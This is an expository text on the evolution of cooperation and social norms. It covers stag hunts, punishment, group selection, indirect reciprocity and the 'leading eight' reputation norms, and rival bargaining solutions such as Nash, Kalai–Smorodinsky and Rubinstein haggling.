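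The process does select good outcomes in some games. Suppose catching a hare also took two people, so that a hare hunter whose partner went for stag got nothing. Then hunting stag would be the better choice whenever more than 3/7 of the others hunted stag, and the process would settle on everyone hunting stag. Kandori and colleagues show that the better equilibrium is selected whenever the worst possible payoff is the same under both strategies.

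If the only options are tit for tat and constant refusal, the repeated donation game is a stag hunt. Tit for tat is risk-dominant under the same condition that predicted cooperation in the experiments Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, which is a discount factor above 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. Random mistakes therefore favour reciprocity over defection when players value the future enough, but this two-strategy contest leaves out the unconditional helpers who undermined reciprocity earlier.

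A population can take so long to reach the norm favoured in the long run that its history determines its norm for as long as anyone is likely to observe it. For example, if each hunter in the valley errs on 1% of days instead of 5%, a tradition of hunting stag lasts about 2,000 years on average. In the review *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), Young applies this theory to contracts, duelling, footbinding and other customs, but stresses how hard it is to apply to real cases.

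### Punishment can support any rule

In the one-off donation game, punishment made helping worthwhile, but people who never punished could drift into the population. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern theory of cultural evolution, showed in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) that punishing non-punishers as well can solve this problem. However, the same strategy can stabilize any costly behavior, whether or not it benefits the group.

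Moralistic punishment, in which people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, keeps non-punishers from spreading by drift. Consider a group of ten in which each act of punishment takes 0.5 from the punisher and 2 from the target. If all nine others punish a rule-breaker, the rule-breaker loses 18. Someone who declines to punish saves 0.5 but loses 16 when the other eight punish them. People occasionally break rules by accident, which reveals who fails to punish and exposes them to this loss.

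This calculation doesn't depend on whether the rule is useful. Everyone obeys a rule to give up 1 to help a neighbour, and everyone also obeys a rule to burn a tenth of their harvest, provided the tenth is worth less than 18. Punishment of this kind can therefore hold a harmful norm in place as firmly as a useful one. It also needs to be common already, since a single moralist among nine rule-breakers would lose 4.5 by punishing them all and change very little.

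In a family of models that García and Traulsen review, cooperation also depends on who can punish whom. Members of a group of five may each put 1 into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. Each contributor gets back only 0.6 of their own contribution, so free-riders earn more. Players may also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. If the only punishers are contributors who punish free-riders, cooperation comes and goes, but these punishers are the most common type in the long run. If everybody can punish everybody, so that free-riders can punish contributors, cooperation collapses. It returns if players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. Real people sometimes punish contributors, so ruling this out in advance builds part of the result into the model.

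### Competition between groups

Boyd, Richerson and others have proposed cultural group selection to explain why helpful norms spread even though many norms, including harmful ones, may be stable within a group. They argue that groups with helpful norms tend to grow, win wars, attract migrants or be imitated by their neighbours, so helpful norms replace harmful ones over time.

Group competition can spread a norm only if groups differ, stay different even though people move between them, and fare better or worse because of those differences. An act that costs the actor c and gives a fellow member b spreads this way only if F, the share of total variation that lies between groups, is greater than c/b. In a 2009 paper, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated F at about 0.08 for cultural values and 0.005 for genes. The benefit would therefore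 have to be more than 12 times the cost for cultural values, and about 200 times for genes.

Unconditional help in our donation game needs an F above 1/3, which neither can reach. The theory is more convincing when reciprocity or punishment already makes each group's norm an equilibrium. Nobody is then worse off on balance for following the norm, so group competition meets no opposing force within the group. It only has to pick among equilibria, which the folk theorem does not do. In the stag hunt, a village of stag hunters can absorb some hare hunters from outside and still out-earn the villages around it, as long as the share of stag hunters stays above 3/4.

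In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson made the best-known attempt to measure how fast cultural group selection works, using records of warfare among small societies in New Guinea. Groups died out often enough for the process to work, but the researchers calculated that a single helpful trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. At that rate, the process could shape human institutions over the long run but could not explain changes within a few generations. Imitation of successful neighbours could be quicker.

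Critics doubt that the measured differences are differences in inherited norms. In 2011, Lamba and Mace compared villages of one people in India, the Pahari Korwa, and found that cooperation varied widely between villages, which they traced to population and ecology. If people cooperate more because their village is small or well supplied, the difference is not inherited, and selection cannot act on it.

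Another worry is that group competition favours whatever makes groups win, which may include hostility to outsiders as well as honesty among neighbours. The argument also doesn't apply to learners who don't live in competing groups, so Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else" still holds for them.

### Power

All of these models let individuals pick up norms freely, by copying whoever does well or whatever is common, but many norms have spread because somebody could impose them. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023), in *Norm Dynamics*, note that dominance hierarchies make some individuals better at enforcing their preferences, which may favour submissiveness in everyone else. They also mention the 282 rules of Hammurabi, king of Mesopotamia in the 18th century BC. One rule ordered that a son who struck his father have his hands cut off, and the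 code influenced others in the region for more than a thousand years.

In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) argues that models of free copying get the origin of morality wrong. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he proposes that by at least the early Middle Paleolithic, some 300,000 years ago, majority coalitions controlled human bands and deliberately made rules for the common good. If so, norms of sharing and restraint spread because most people wanted them and could act together against anyone who didn't.

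This favors cooperation, but only while the majority holds power. On Cofnas's view, the norms that prevail depend largely on the balance of power among factions. He sees few limits in principle on what the strong can impose, though rules that frustrate many people's impulses provoke resistance and are less stable. A small elite with better weapons could use the same means to establish tribute or serfdom. The evidence for the prehistoric part of his account is necessarily indirect, and Cofnas calls all naturalistic accounts of morality speculative.

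### Which conditions favour cooperation

Being able to leave a bad partner does not always sustain cooperation. If someone who refuses to help can immediately find an unsuspecting new partner, they get a payoff of 3 every round, while each member of a loyal pair gets 2. If the search takes even one round, the refuser averages 1.5, less than a loyal partner gets. So partner choice supports cooperation when new partners are hard to find or know something about the people who approach them. It also works better when most people help, because where most people refuse, someone who leaves a refuser is likely to meet another.

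Group structure has stronger support. When people meet their own type more often than by chance, cooperators get more of the benefits of cooperation. Let r be the extra probability of meeting one's own type. In the one-off donation game, rare helpers spread among refusers only if r is above 1/3. With an average of four rounds per match, tit for tat spreads only if r is above 1/9. Repetition and structure reinforce each other, which fits simulations by van Veelen and colleagues. Populations with repetition alone mostly defected, but adding a small amount of assortment was enough to bring high cooperation through conditional strategies.

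Population structure can also reverse the result of the stag hunt. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, weak selection in almost any structured population favours stag if 4σ + 0 > 3 + 3σ, where σ depends on the structure. This simplifies to σ > 3. A large population that mixes freely has σ = 1, so selection favours hare.

Copying successful people can make helping spread or decline, depending on whom learners compare. For example, helpers in one village might earn about 2 each, while refusers in the next village earn 0. A single refuser among the helpers would earn 3. Learners who copy the highest earner they can find will copy that refuser, and helping will decline, while those who copy the usual practice of the more prosperous village will copy helping. Simple models of imitation tend to assume the first kind of learner, and cultural group selection relies on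 the second.

Copying the majority spreads whichever behaviour is already common, whether or not it is cooperative. In a standard model, if x is the share of people who help, conformity changes x each generation by D·x(1 − x)(2x − 1), and copying higher earners reduces it by s·x(1 − x). D and s measure how strongly people copy the majority and higher earners. With D = 0.3 and s = 0.1, helping grows only if x is above 2/3, and it can then last without any punishment or memory. A village where 80% help will move towards everyone helping, while one that starts at 60% will eventually stop helping, despite its initial majority of helpers.

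## Reputation: the few norms that keep strangers helping

In the cases so far, people who refuse to help lose out because their partner remembers the refusal or their group punishes it. But many dealings are between strangers who won't meet again. A stranger may still have a reason to help if word gets around. For example, Ann helps Ben, Cara hears about it, and Cara later helps Ann. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, as opposed to direct reciprocity such as tit for tat.

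In each round of the standard model, two random members of a large population meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up c so that the recipient gains b, or refuse. Everyone has a good or bad reputation, and everyone learns what the donor did and updates the donor's reputation. A reputation norm consists of an assessment rule, which determines how an act changes the donor's reputation, and an action rule, which determines whom a donor should help.

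### Why it isn't enough to score acts

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a norm called image scoring. In its simplest form, helping gives a donor a good reputation and refusing gives the donor a bad one, whoever the recipient is. Donors help recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones.

Whether people will follow such a norm depends on what a good reputation is worth to them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that under norms of this simple kind, a good reputation is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. A reputation lasts until its owner next acts as donor, and between two turns as donor a person has, on average, one turn as recipient. In that turn, a person with a good reputation gets b and a person with a bad one gets nothing.

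Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and Ann meets a known cheat. If she follows the action rule and refuses to help him, she saves 1 but gets a bad reputation and loses 3 in later help, so she does better by helping him. The same holds for everyone else, so people who help indiscriminately earn more than those who follow the norm, and they spread. Once they are common, someone who always refuses to help can still get help from nearly everyone.

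Accidents do further damage, as Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*. A donor who tries to help but fails gets a bad reputation. The next donor to meet that person refuses to help and gets a bad reputation too, and so on. If 1% of attempts to help fail, the share of people with good reputations shrinks by 1% each time everyone has had a turn as donor. It halves in about 69 turns and keeps falling until nobody helps.

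### Eight norms out of 4,096

The remedy is to take into account whom the donor helped or refused. Suppose an assessment rule can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and in each the donor can end up good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule has to cover only the four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. Together they make 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms. ("Good" and "bad" are only labels, however, and swapping them throughout a norm leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, therefore count 2,080 distinct norms.)

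Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 in two papers, in 2004 and 2006. They assumed that people sometimes make mistakes but always agree about one another's reputations. Eight norms kept cooperation close to its maximum and resisted every rare alternative strategy. These leading eight agree on five of the eight judgements:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor helps and becomes | Donor refuses and becomes |
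|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | open | good |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Bad | open | open |

The five shared judgements reduce to four principles. Good people who help one another stay good, which keeps cooperation going. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad, which identifies defectors. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good, so Ann can turn the cheat away without hurting her own reputation. A bad person who helps a good one becomes good again, so a single accident doesn't shut anyone out for long.

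The other three judgements can each go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Theorists number them L1 to L8:

| Norm | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
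| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad |

The action rules are nearly identical. Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, except that under L1 and L2 bad donors also help bad recipients, because doing so can make the donors good again.

The search left these three judgements open because they hardly ever matter when reputations are public and mistakes are rare. If 2% of people are bad, two bad people meet in only 1 encounter in 2,500. A good person who follows the norm never helps a bad one, so the judgement of that act affects only people who break the rule.

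The principle about making amends is less firm than the other three. Glynatsi and colleagues describe another sixteen norms under which a bad person becomes good by *refusing* to help a good one. Refusing saves the bad person c, the amount a helper gives up, that turn, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. That has to exceed c, so these norms are stable only when b, the benefit of being helped, is more than 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, there are 24 stable cooperative norms instead of eight. When b is less than 2c, the only stable cooperative norms are those that restore a good reputation through helping.

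### How much error stern judging can stand

Under stern judging (L6), a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and becomes bad otherwise. A good reputation is again worth b. Suppose now that each public assessment has a chance m of coming out the wrong way round. Ann meets a good recipient. If she helps, she becomes good with probability 1 − m, and if she refuses, with probability m. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2m, and it is worthwhile when

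(1 − 2m)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, m must stay below 1/3. When the recipient is bad, a donor who refuses saves c and protects her reputation, so she has no reason to help.

The norm can remain stable while working badly. At m = 0.3, individuals still benefit from following stern judging, but at any moment 30% of the population have a bad reputation they did nothing to deserve, and nobody helps them.

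Other errors also raise the threshold for b/c. If a share e of attempts to help fail, and observers mistake a share f of refusals for help, Glynatsi and colleagues find that b/c must exceed 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − f)]. With all three error rates at 10%, the benefit of help must be more than about 1.54 times its cost. Simple standing (L3) has the same threshold, although people who break the rules lose less under it. Among the eight norms, L7 stays stable over the widest range of errors.

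Patience matters too. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models learning agents and finds that they can sustain all eight norms when reputations are almost always visible and the discount factor is above c/b. Ann and Ben faced the same threshold under grim trigger, so reputation lets strangers cooperate on the same terms as regular partners, provided that everyone knows everyone's record.

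### Other games and larger groups

The donation game is only one kind of cooperation problem. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, let the assessment rule also depend on the other player's act, which raises the number of norms to 1,048,576. They tested every norm on three families of two-player games: prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, and snowdrift games (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate).

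All of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but six of them fail in many of the other games. In the stag hunt described earlier, two hunters who both go for stag get 4 each, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 3. Suppose a good hunter meets a bad one who is going for stag to make amends. Under L1, the good hunter should refuse to join, which earns 3. Joining earns 4, and the hunter keeps a good reputation because L1 also counts helping a bad person as good. People who cooperate with everybody therefore do better than those who follow the norm.

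L2 and L6 avoid this because they are what Peña and colleagues call consistent, meaning that people become good only by acting exactly as the action rule requires. L6 still has a weakness in some snowdrift games. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and someone who cooperates with a defector gets 3 while the defector gets 4.5. When two bad people meet in a population that follows L6, both defect, become good and cooperate in their next encounter, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5 each. A newcomer who cooperates to make amends gets 3, remains bad, gets 3 again by cooperating with a good partner and only then becomes good. The newcomer's total is 6, so this way of acting spreads. L2 already requires bad people to make amends, and it is the only one of the eight that remains stable in all three families as errors become very rare.

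Peña and colleagues conclude that lists of successful norms are partly artifacts of the games used to test them. Their search also found cooperative systems in which someone with a bad reputation regains a good one by defecting. They liken one of these systems to honour cultures, in which people who have lost face recover it by retaliating rather than apologising. These systems are stable in every stag hunt and snowdrift game, and in many prisoner's dilemmas, including our donation game.

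In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the model to groups of three playing the shared-pool game from the discussion of punishment. Even when the pool grew by a factor of only 1.1, 128 norms sustained cooperation. All of them require players to contribute when both of the others are good, and require a good player to hold back when exactly one of the others is bad. The team also found this pattern in groups of four, though the language models they tested followed it only in part.

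A single bad member is thus enough to stop a good player from contributing, which keeps free-riders from getting started. But this strictness can also destroy cooperation. Under 12 of the 128 group norms, if too few people are good, reputations keep getting worse until almost everyone is bad and cooperation ends. This doesn't happen in pairs, where even a population in which nearly everyone is bad eventually recovers, because errors make a few people good and others regain their standing by helping them.

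### When people disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result depends on everyone sharing the same opinions. Suppose instead that people judge for themselves, and that Ann misreads something Ben did and thinks he is bad while everyone else thinks he is good. Cara then helps Ben. Under stern judging, Ann concludes that Cara is bad and the others conclude that she is good, so they now disagree about Cara as well as Ben.

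Barring errors, two observers agree about a donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. If each assessment is wrong with probability m, the amount by which their agreement exceeds one half shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2m)² each time everyone acts as donor. With m = 0.05, agreement falls to about 77% after three rounds and 56% after ten, approaching the 50% expected by chance. By then about half the population sees a person as good whether that person always refuses to help or always follows the norm, so reputations no longer give anyone a reason to help.

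Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when people sometimes misperceive what others do. Even when one of the eight evolves, cooperation may drop considerably if errors are common. But errors harm some norms more than others. Under simple standing, a donor becomes bad only by refusing to help a good person, so Ann would still think Cara good after she helped Ben. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki cite a mathematical analysis showing that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable with private opinions and errors, whereas stern judging cannot.

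More lenient observers don't repair the damage. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) simulated equal numbers of L1 players, unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers, with a 5% chance of misperceiving an act. L1 players judged each other bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate. When they also forgave 5% of bad acts at random, that figure rose to 12.5%, and the share of refusers they judged good rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. Forgiving an act that others still judged bad created more disagreement. Occasionally helping a bad person without changing one's opinion of them did slightly better, but it never led to full cooperation.

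Cooperation withstands observers' mistakes better when reputations have more than two levels. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels good and bad with scores, for example from −5 to 5. Each act moves the donor's score by one point, and people with a score of zero or more count as good, so one misjudged act rarely changes how others treat the donor. Four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misperceived 10% of acts.

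People can also keep their opinions in agreement by talking. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki cite estimates that reputations and gossip come up in about two-thirds of human conversation. This makes the assumption of shared opinions more plausible for a village than for a large city.

### Which norms win when they compete

A stable norm lasts once it is common, but it may never become common. Always refusing to help is also stable under any assessment rule, because a good reputation brings no benefit where nobody helps. To see which norms spread, Murase and Hilbe simulated competition among all 2,080. In their model, 50 players see every act but form their own opinions, sometimes wrongly. Players copy others who earn more, and occasionally try a norm at random. The study ran about 550 million simulations, each of a million donation games.

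When everybody mixed freely, average cooperation stayed below 20%. Norms such as L1 could replace refusal, but the cycle that undermined tit for tat then repeated. Unconditional helpers, who lose less to errors than L1 players do, spread and let refusers take over again.

Results were very different when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50. Players met only members of their own group and usually copied them, but occasionally copied an outsider who earned more. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates, mostly under L1 and a close variant. A few groups of refusers survived and kept unconditional helpers from taking over the other groups. High cooperation required both many groups and norms that take the donor's own reputation into account. With simpler norms, cooperation tended to stay below 50%.

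A different norm, stern judging, was the strongest competitor of the four compared in another model with groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) assumes that members of a group share all their opinions through gossip but also deal with outsiders, and that people move to groups that earn more. A group that used stern judging could take over from a minority position. If people couldn't change groups, cooperation weakened quickly as the number of separately judging groups grew. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) places people in a network where they learn a stranger's reputation from the stranger's neighbours and copy their own neighbours' strategies. L7 and L8 withstood scarce information best in that model.

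| Model | Who shares opinions | Best norms | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peña and colleagues | Everyone | L2 | bad | bad |
| Kessinger and colleagues | Members of a group | L6 | bad | good |
| Murase and Hilbe | Nobody | L1 | good | bad |
| Podder and colleagues | Network neighbours, in part | L7, L8 | good (L7), bad (L8) | bad |

Models differ on whether good people may help bad ones. A society whose members agree about one another's reputations can condemn such help, which gives it some protection against indiscriminate helpers. Where opinions differ, condemning it leads to more disputes, because observers may disagree about whether the recipient is bad. Two groups of equally sensible learners could therefore come to opposite views of the same kind act, depending on how well information about reputations spreads.

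There is more agreement that bad people shouldn't regain good standing by refusing to help one another. Murase and Hilbe show that if they could, a population of refusers would be full of people with good reputations, and a cooperative norm would struggle to get started. Stern judging is the exception in the table, but Kessinger and colleagues compared only norms that ignore the donor's own reputation. Such norms can't approve of a good person refusing to help a bad one without also approving when a bad person does the same.

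The four principles have stronger support, because the searches by Ohtsuki and Iwasa, Peña and colleagues, and Murase and Hilbe could have found quite different norms. Three of the principles appear whenever reputations sustain cooperation in these models: approve of help between good people, disapprove of a good person who refuses another, and accept a good person's refusal of a bad one. This is fairly good evidence of convergence in behaviour among learners that can observe and remember one another. But it covers only norms with two reputations, and most of the models use the donation game. It also depends on which kinds of norm theorists allow. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of double-sided social norms* (2023) describes norms that also change the recipient's reputation, and under some of them a person who is refused help gains standing.

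### Whether people judge this way

In laboratory studies, people reward those who help, but the evidence is mixed on whether they excuse a justified refusal, such as refusing someone who has refused others. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Manfred Milinski and colleagues found that players treated refusers alike whether or not they could see that the refusal was justified. Aljaž Ule and colleagues let players pay a small fee to learn whom a person had helped or refused. Among players who helped conditionally, those who considered only whether the person had helped were about twice as common as those who also considered whom. But in experiments by Gary Bolton and colleagues, cooperation was highest when donors could see both what a recipient had done and how the person they had helped or refused had behaved before that.

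Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good) in 16 scenarios. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. They saw refusing a bad person as roughly neutral, not good, which falls between image scoring and the leading eight. They rated donors who helped bad recipients favorably, only about 4 points below those who helped good ones, which is much closer to L1 than to stern judging. The extra credit for choosing a good recipient was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other, although the groups were based only on a preference between two painters.

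Participants in Tateishi and Imada's study judged other people's choices and had little to remember, whereas Milinski's players had to keep track of many past moves during a real game, so memory may explain part of the disagreement. But participants' ratings also conflicted with their own choices within Tateishi and Imada's study. When asked whether they would give to each donor themselves, participants were *more* willing to give to someone who had refused a good person than to someone who had refused a bad one, the opposite of what the leading eight require.

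## Fair division: rival solutions to the bargaining problem

A reputation norm settles whom to help, but not how to share the gains from cooperation. The folk theorem leaves that open too. Ann could average 2.5 per round and Ben 0.5, or both could average 2, and most people would call only the equal arrangement fair. Whether learners would converge on fairness depends partly on whether there is one definite standard of fairness.

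### The bargaining problem

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by agreeing, and several agreements are possible. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the possible agreements.

Suppose A and B can share 100 units of some good. A gets 1 unit of utility from each. B gets 3 from each of the first 70 and nothing from any beyond that. If they don't agree, both get 0 utility.

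Utility here measures preferences, including preferences about risk. For example, B is indifferent between 35 units for certain and a coin toss between 70 units and none, so the utility of 35 units lies halfway between the utilities of 70 units and none. Choices like this determine B's utilities except for the zero point and unit of the utility scale, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets the zero at the disagreement point, which leaves only the size of the utility unit arbitrary.

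If A keeps x units, and x is at least 30, A gains x and B gains 3(100 − x). Four well-known rules divide the units as follows:

| Rule | What it selects | Condition here | A's units | Gains of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | x × 3(100 − x) is largest | 50 | 50, 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the most each could hope to gain | x/100 = 3(100 − x)/210 | 59 | 59, 124 |
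| Egalitarian | Equal gains | x = 3(100 − x) | 75 | 75, 75 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total gain | x + 3(100 − x) is largest | 30 | 30, 210 |

A sensible person could defend any of these rules. But if A claims 59 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B claims 50 under Nash's, the claims total 109 and the deal fails. The same can happen to artificial agents that have learned different rules.

The disagreement point matters as much as the rule. If A could get 40 units without B's consent, Nash's rule would maximise (x − 40) × 3(100 − x) and give A 70 units instead of 50. If A were strong enough to take all 100, A would have no need to bargain.

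### Changing the unit

Dividing all of B's utilities by 6, so that B gets 0.5 from each of the first 70 units, doesn't change any of B's choices. Nash's rule still gives A 50 units, because every product of the two gains shrinks by the same factor. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives A 59, because B's gain and B's best possible gain shrink by the same factor. But the egalitarian rule now gives A 33 units instead of 75, and the utilitarian rule gives A all 100 instead of 30.

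To use the egalitarian or utilitarian rule, the parties have to know how much a unit of B's utility counts against a unit of A's, and the choices they make on their own behalf don't reveal this. Humans can make rough comparisons because they have similar bodies and can imagine being in one another's place. Two learners with very different make-ups would have no obvious way to do so. If they converged on any rule, it seems more likely to be one that doesn't need the comparison.

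### Which axiom each rule gives up

Nash derived his rule from four axioms. The parties shouldn't settle on an agreement if another would be better for both (Pareto optimality). If their positions are the same, they should gain equally (symmetry). Changing the unit of someone's utility shouldn't change the agreement (scale invariance). And removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the agreement either (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

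In the example, suppose first that B values all 100 units, not just 70. If we measure A's utility in multiples of 50 and B's in multiples of 150, their gains add up to 2 however they split the units, so the parties are in the same position. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then give each a gain of 1, or 50 units. B's indifference to units beyond 70 only removes agreements they had not chosen, so by independence they should still choose 50 each. Nash's proof of the general case likewise rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party 1, fits the possible agreements inside a symmetric set, and then removes the agreements that were not originally possible.

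Critics have attacked independence more than any other axiom. Suppose a law bars B from taking more than 50 units. Nash's rule still gives each party 50. But the law lowers B's highest possible utility from 210 to 150, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises A's share from 59 units to 67, although the old agreement is still available. Someone who accepts independence will find this absurd. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reply that B has lost good prospects, and that a fair division should reflect what people stood to gain.

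Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that B not end up worse off when B's opportunities improve and A's possible gains stay the same. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose B comes to get 7 from each of the first 20 units and 1.4 from each of the next 50. All 70 units are still worth 210 to B, and any smaller number is worth more than before. Yet Nash's rule now gives B only 20 units worth 140, down from 50 units worth 150. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's gain rises from 124 to 151.

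The egalitarian rule, which Rachmilevitch credits to work by Ehud Kalai in 1977, satisfies both independence and monotonicity. It gives up scale invariance instead.

The utilitarian rule also lacks scale invariance, and it can violate monotonicity. It has an advantage when people can agree before they know their circumstances. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether A and B face the original problem or its mirror image, in which A gets 3 from each of the first 70 units and B gets 1 from every unit. If they wait for the toss and then use Nash's rule, each gains either 50 or 150, an average of 100. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule they average 91, and under the egalitarian rule 75. If they agree beforehand that whoever values the units more will take 70, each averages 120. All four rules would select that agreement before the toss, but only the utilitarian rule still selects it afterwards.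 Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule that always gives the same result before and after such a toss must be utilitarian.

If A and B were alike, and each got 1 from every unit, the first three rules in the table would give each 50. The utilitarian rule would rank all divisions equally, since the total is always 100, but it could use equality to break the tie. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) found that two-person rules satisfying Myerson's conditions are exactly the utilitarian ones with a tie-breaker of this kind. All four rules can therefore respect symmetry, and they disagree only when the parties differ. If many kinds of learner split things equally with others like themselves, that would be evidence for symmetry, but it wouldn't show which rule they would follow when needs or prospects differed.

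### Would everyone find the same axioms?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are closer to each other than either is to the utilitarian rule, judging by the problems on which each pair differs most. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) makes this comparison with each party's best possible gain set to 1. The greatest distance between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky is about 0.37, in a case where Nash's rule gives the parties 0.5 and 1 and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each 2/3. The utilitarian rule can be about 0.71 from either, when one party has a tiny advantage and the utilitarian rule gives that party almost everything while the other two rules split the gains almost evenly. Learners who had settled on Nash's rule would find Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainers a bit strange, but not outrageous.

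*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents who want to cooperate but can't communicate, so each has to guess which agreement the others would choose. It suggests that they look for a simple rule with plausible axioms, in the hope that others who do the same will find the same axioms. The paper describes this argument as informal, but adds that the literature is so large that people have probably already discovered the most plausible and easily found rules.

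Human theorists still haven't agreed on a solution, even though they can read one another's papers. According to *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), it is widely recognised that no single approach is correct. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) offers new axioms that lead to a utilitarian rule with each party's best gain set to 1. In the 100-unit case, this rule gives A 30 units, whatever unit B's utility is measured in. The axioms conflict with Nash's independence axiom but include a weaker version of it that both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfy. Theorists already knew the utilitarian rule, so there may be few serious candidates even though new arguments for them keep appearing. That gives some hope that distant reasoners would recognise one another's rules, but much less hope that they would all pick the same one.

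### Haggling

Instead of asking which division is fair, one can model the bargaining itself. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, two people take turns to propose a division until one of them accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by the discount factor δ. Let v be the share that the proposer can expect. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can then expect v, which is worth δv now. The proposer therefore offers δv and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, or

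v = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 53% and the responder 47%. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach a half.

In the 100-unit case, if A proposes first, A gets 100/(1 + δ) units, which approaches the Nash division of 50 as δ approaches 1. B's payoff of 3 from each unit doesn't change this, because B only compares B's own possible deals with each other. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, and self-interested bargainers can reach it without any idea of fairness.

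Rubinstein's players reach an equal split only if they are equally patient, though. If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other player 0.98, the proposer gets (1 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 67%. The players must also know each other's patience and reason correctly about an endless series of offers. The model is a good argument that patient, well-informed bargainers will behave in similar ways, but that behaviour includes giving a smaller share to the less patient player.

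### Populations that learn to split equally

Most creatures don't reason like Rubinstein's bargainers, so evolutionary models are more relevant to them. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses the game described earlier, in which two people each name a share and get nothing if the shares total more than 100%. He first supposes that everyone makes the same demand. If all demand 60%, they all get nothing, and someone who asks for 30% does better. If all demand 30%, someone who asks for slightly more does better. A population can settle securely on a single demand only if that demand is half. Skyrms calls this the Darwinian veil of ignorance, because a strategy that meets copies of itself can't rely on being in the better position.

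But a population can also settle on a mixture of demands. Suppose half demand 2/3 and half demand 1/3. The modest half always get 1/3. The greedy half get 2/3 when they meet a modest person and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. Someone who demands 1/2 gets it only when they meet a modest person and averages 1/4, so fair demands can't spread.

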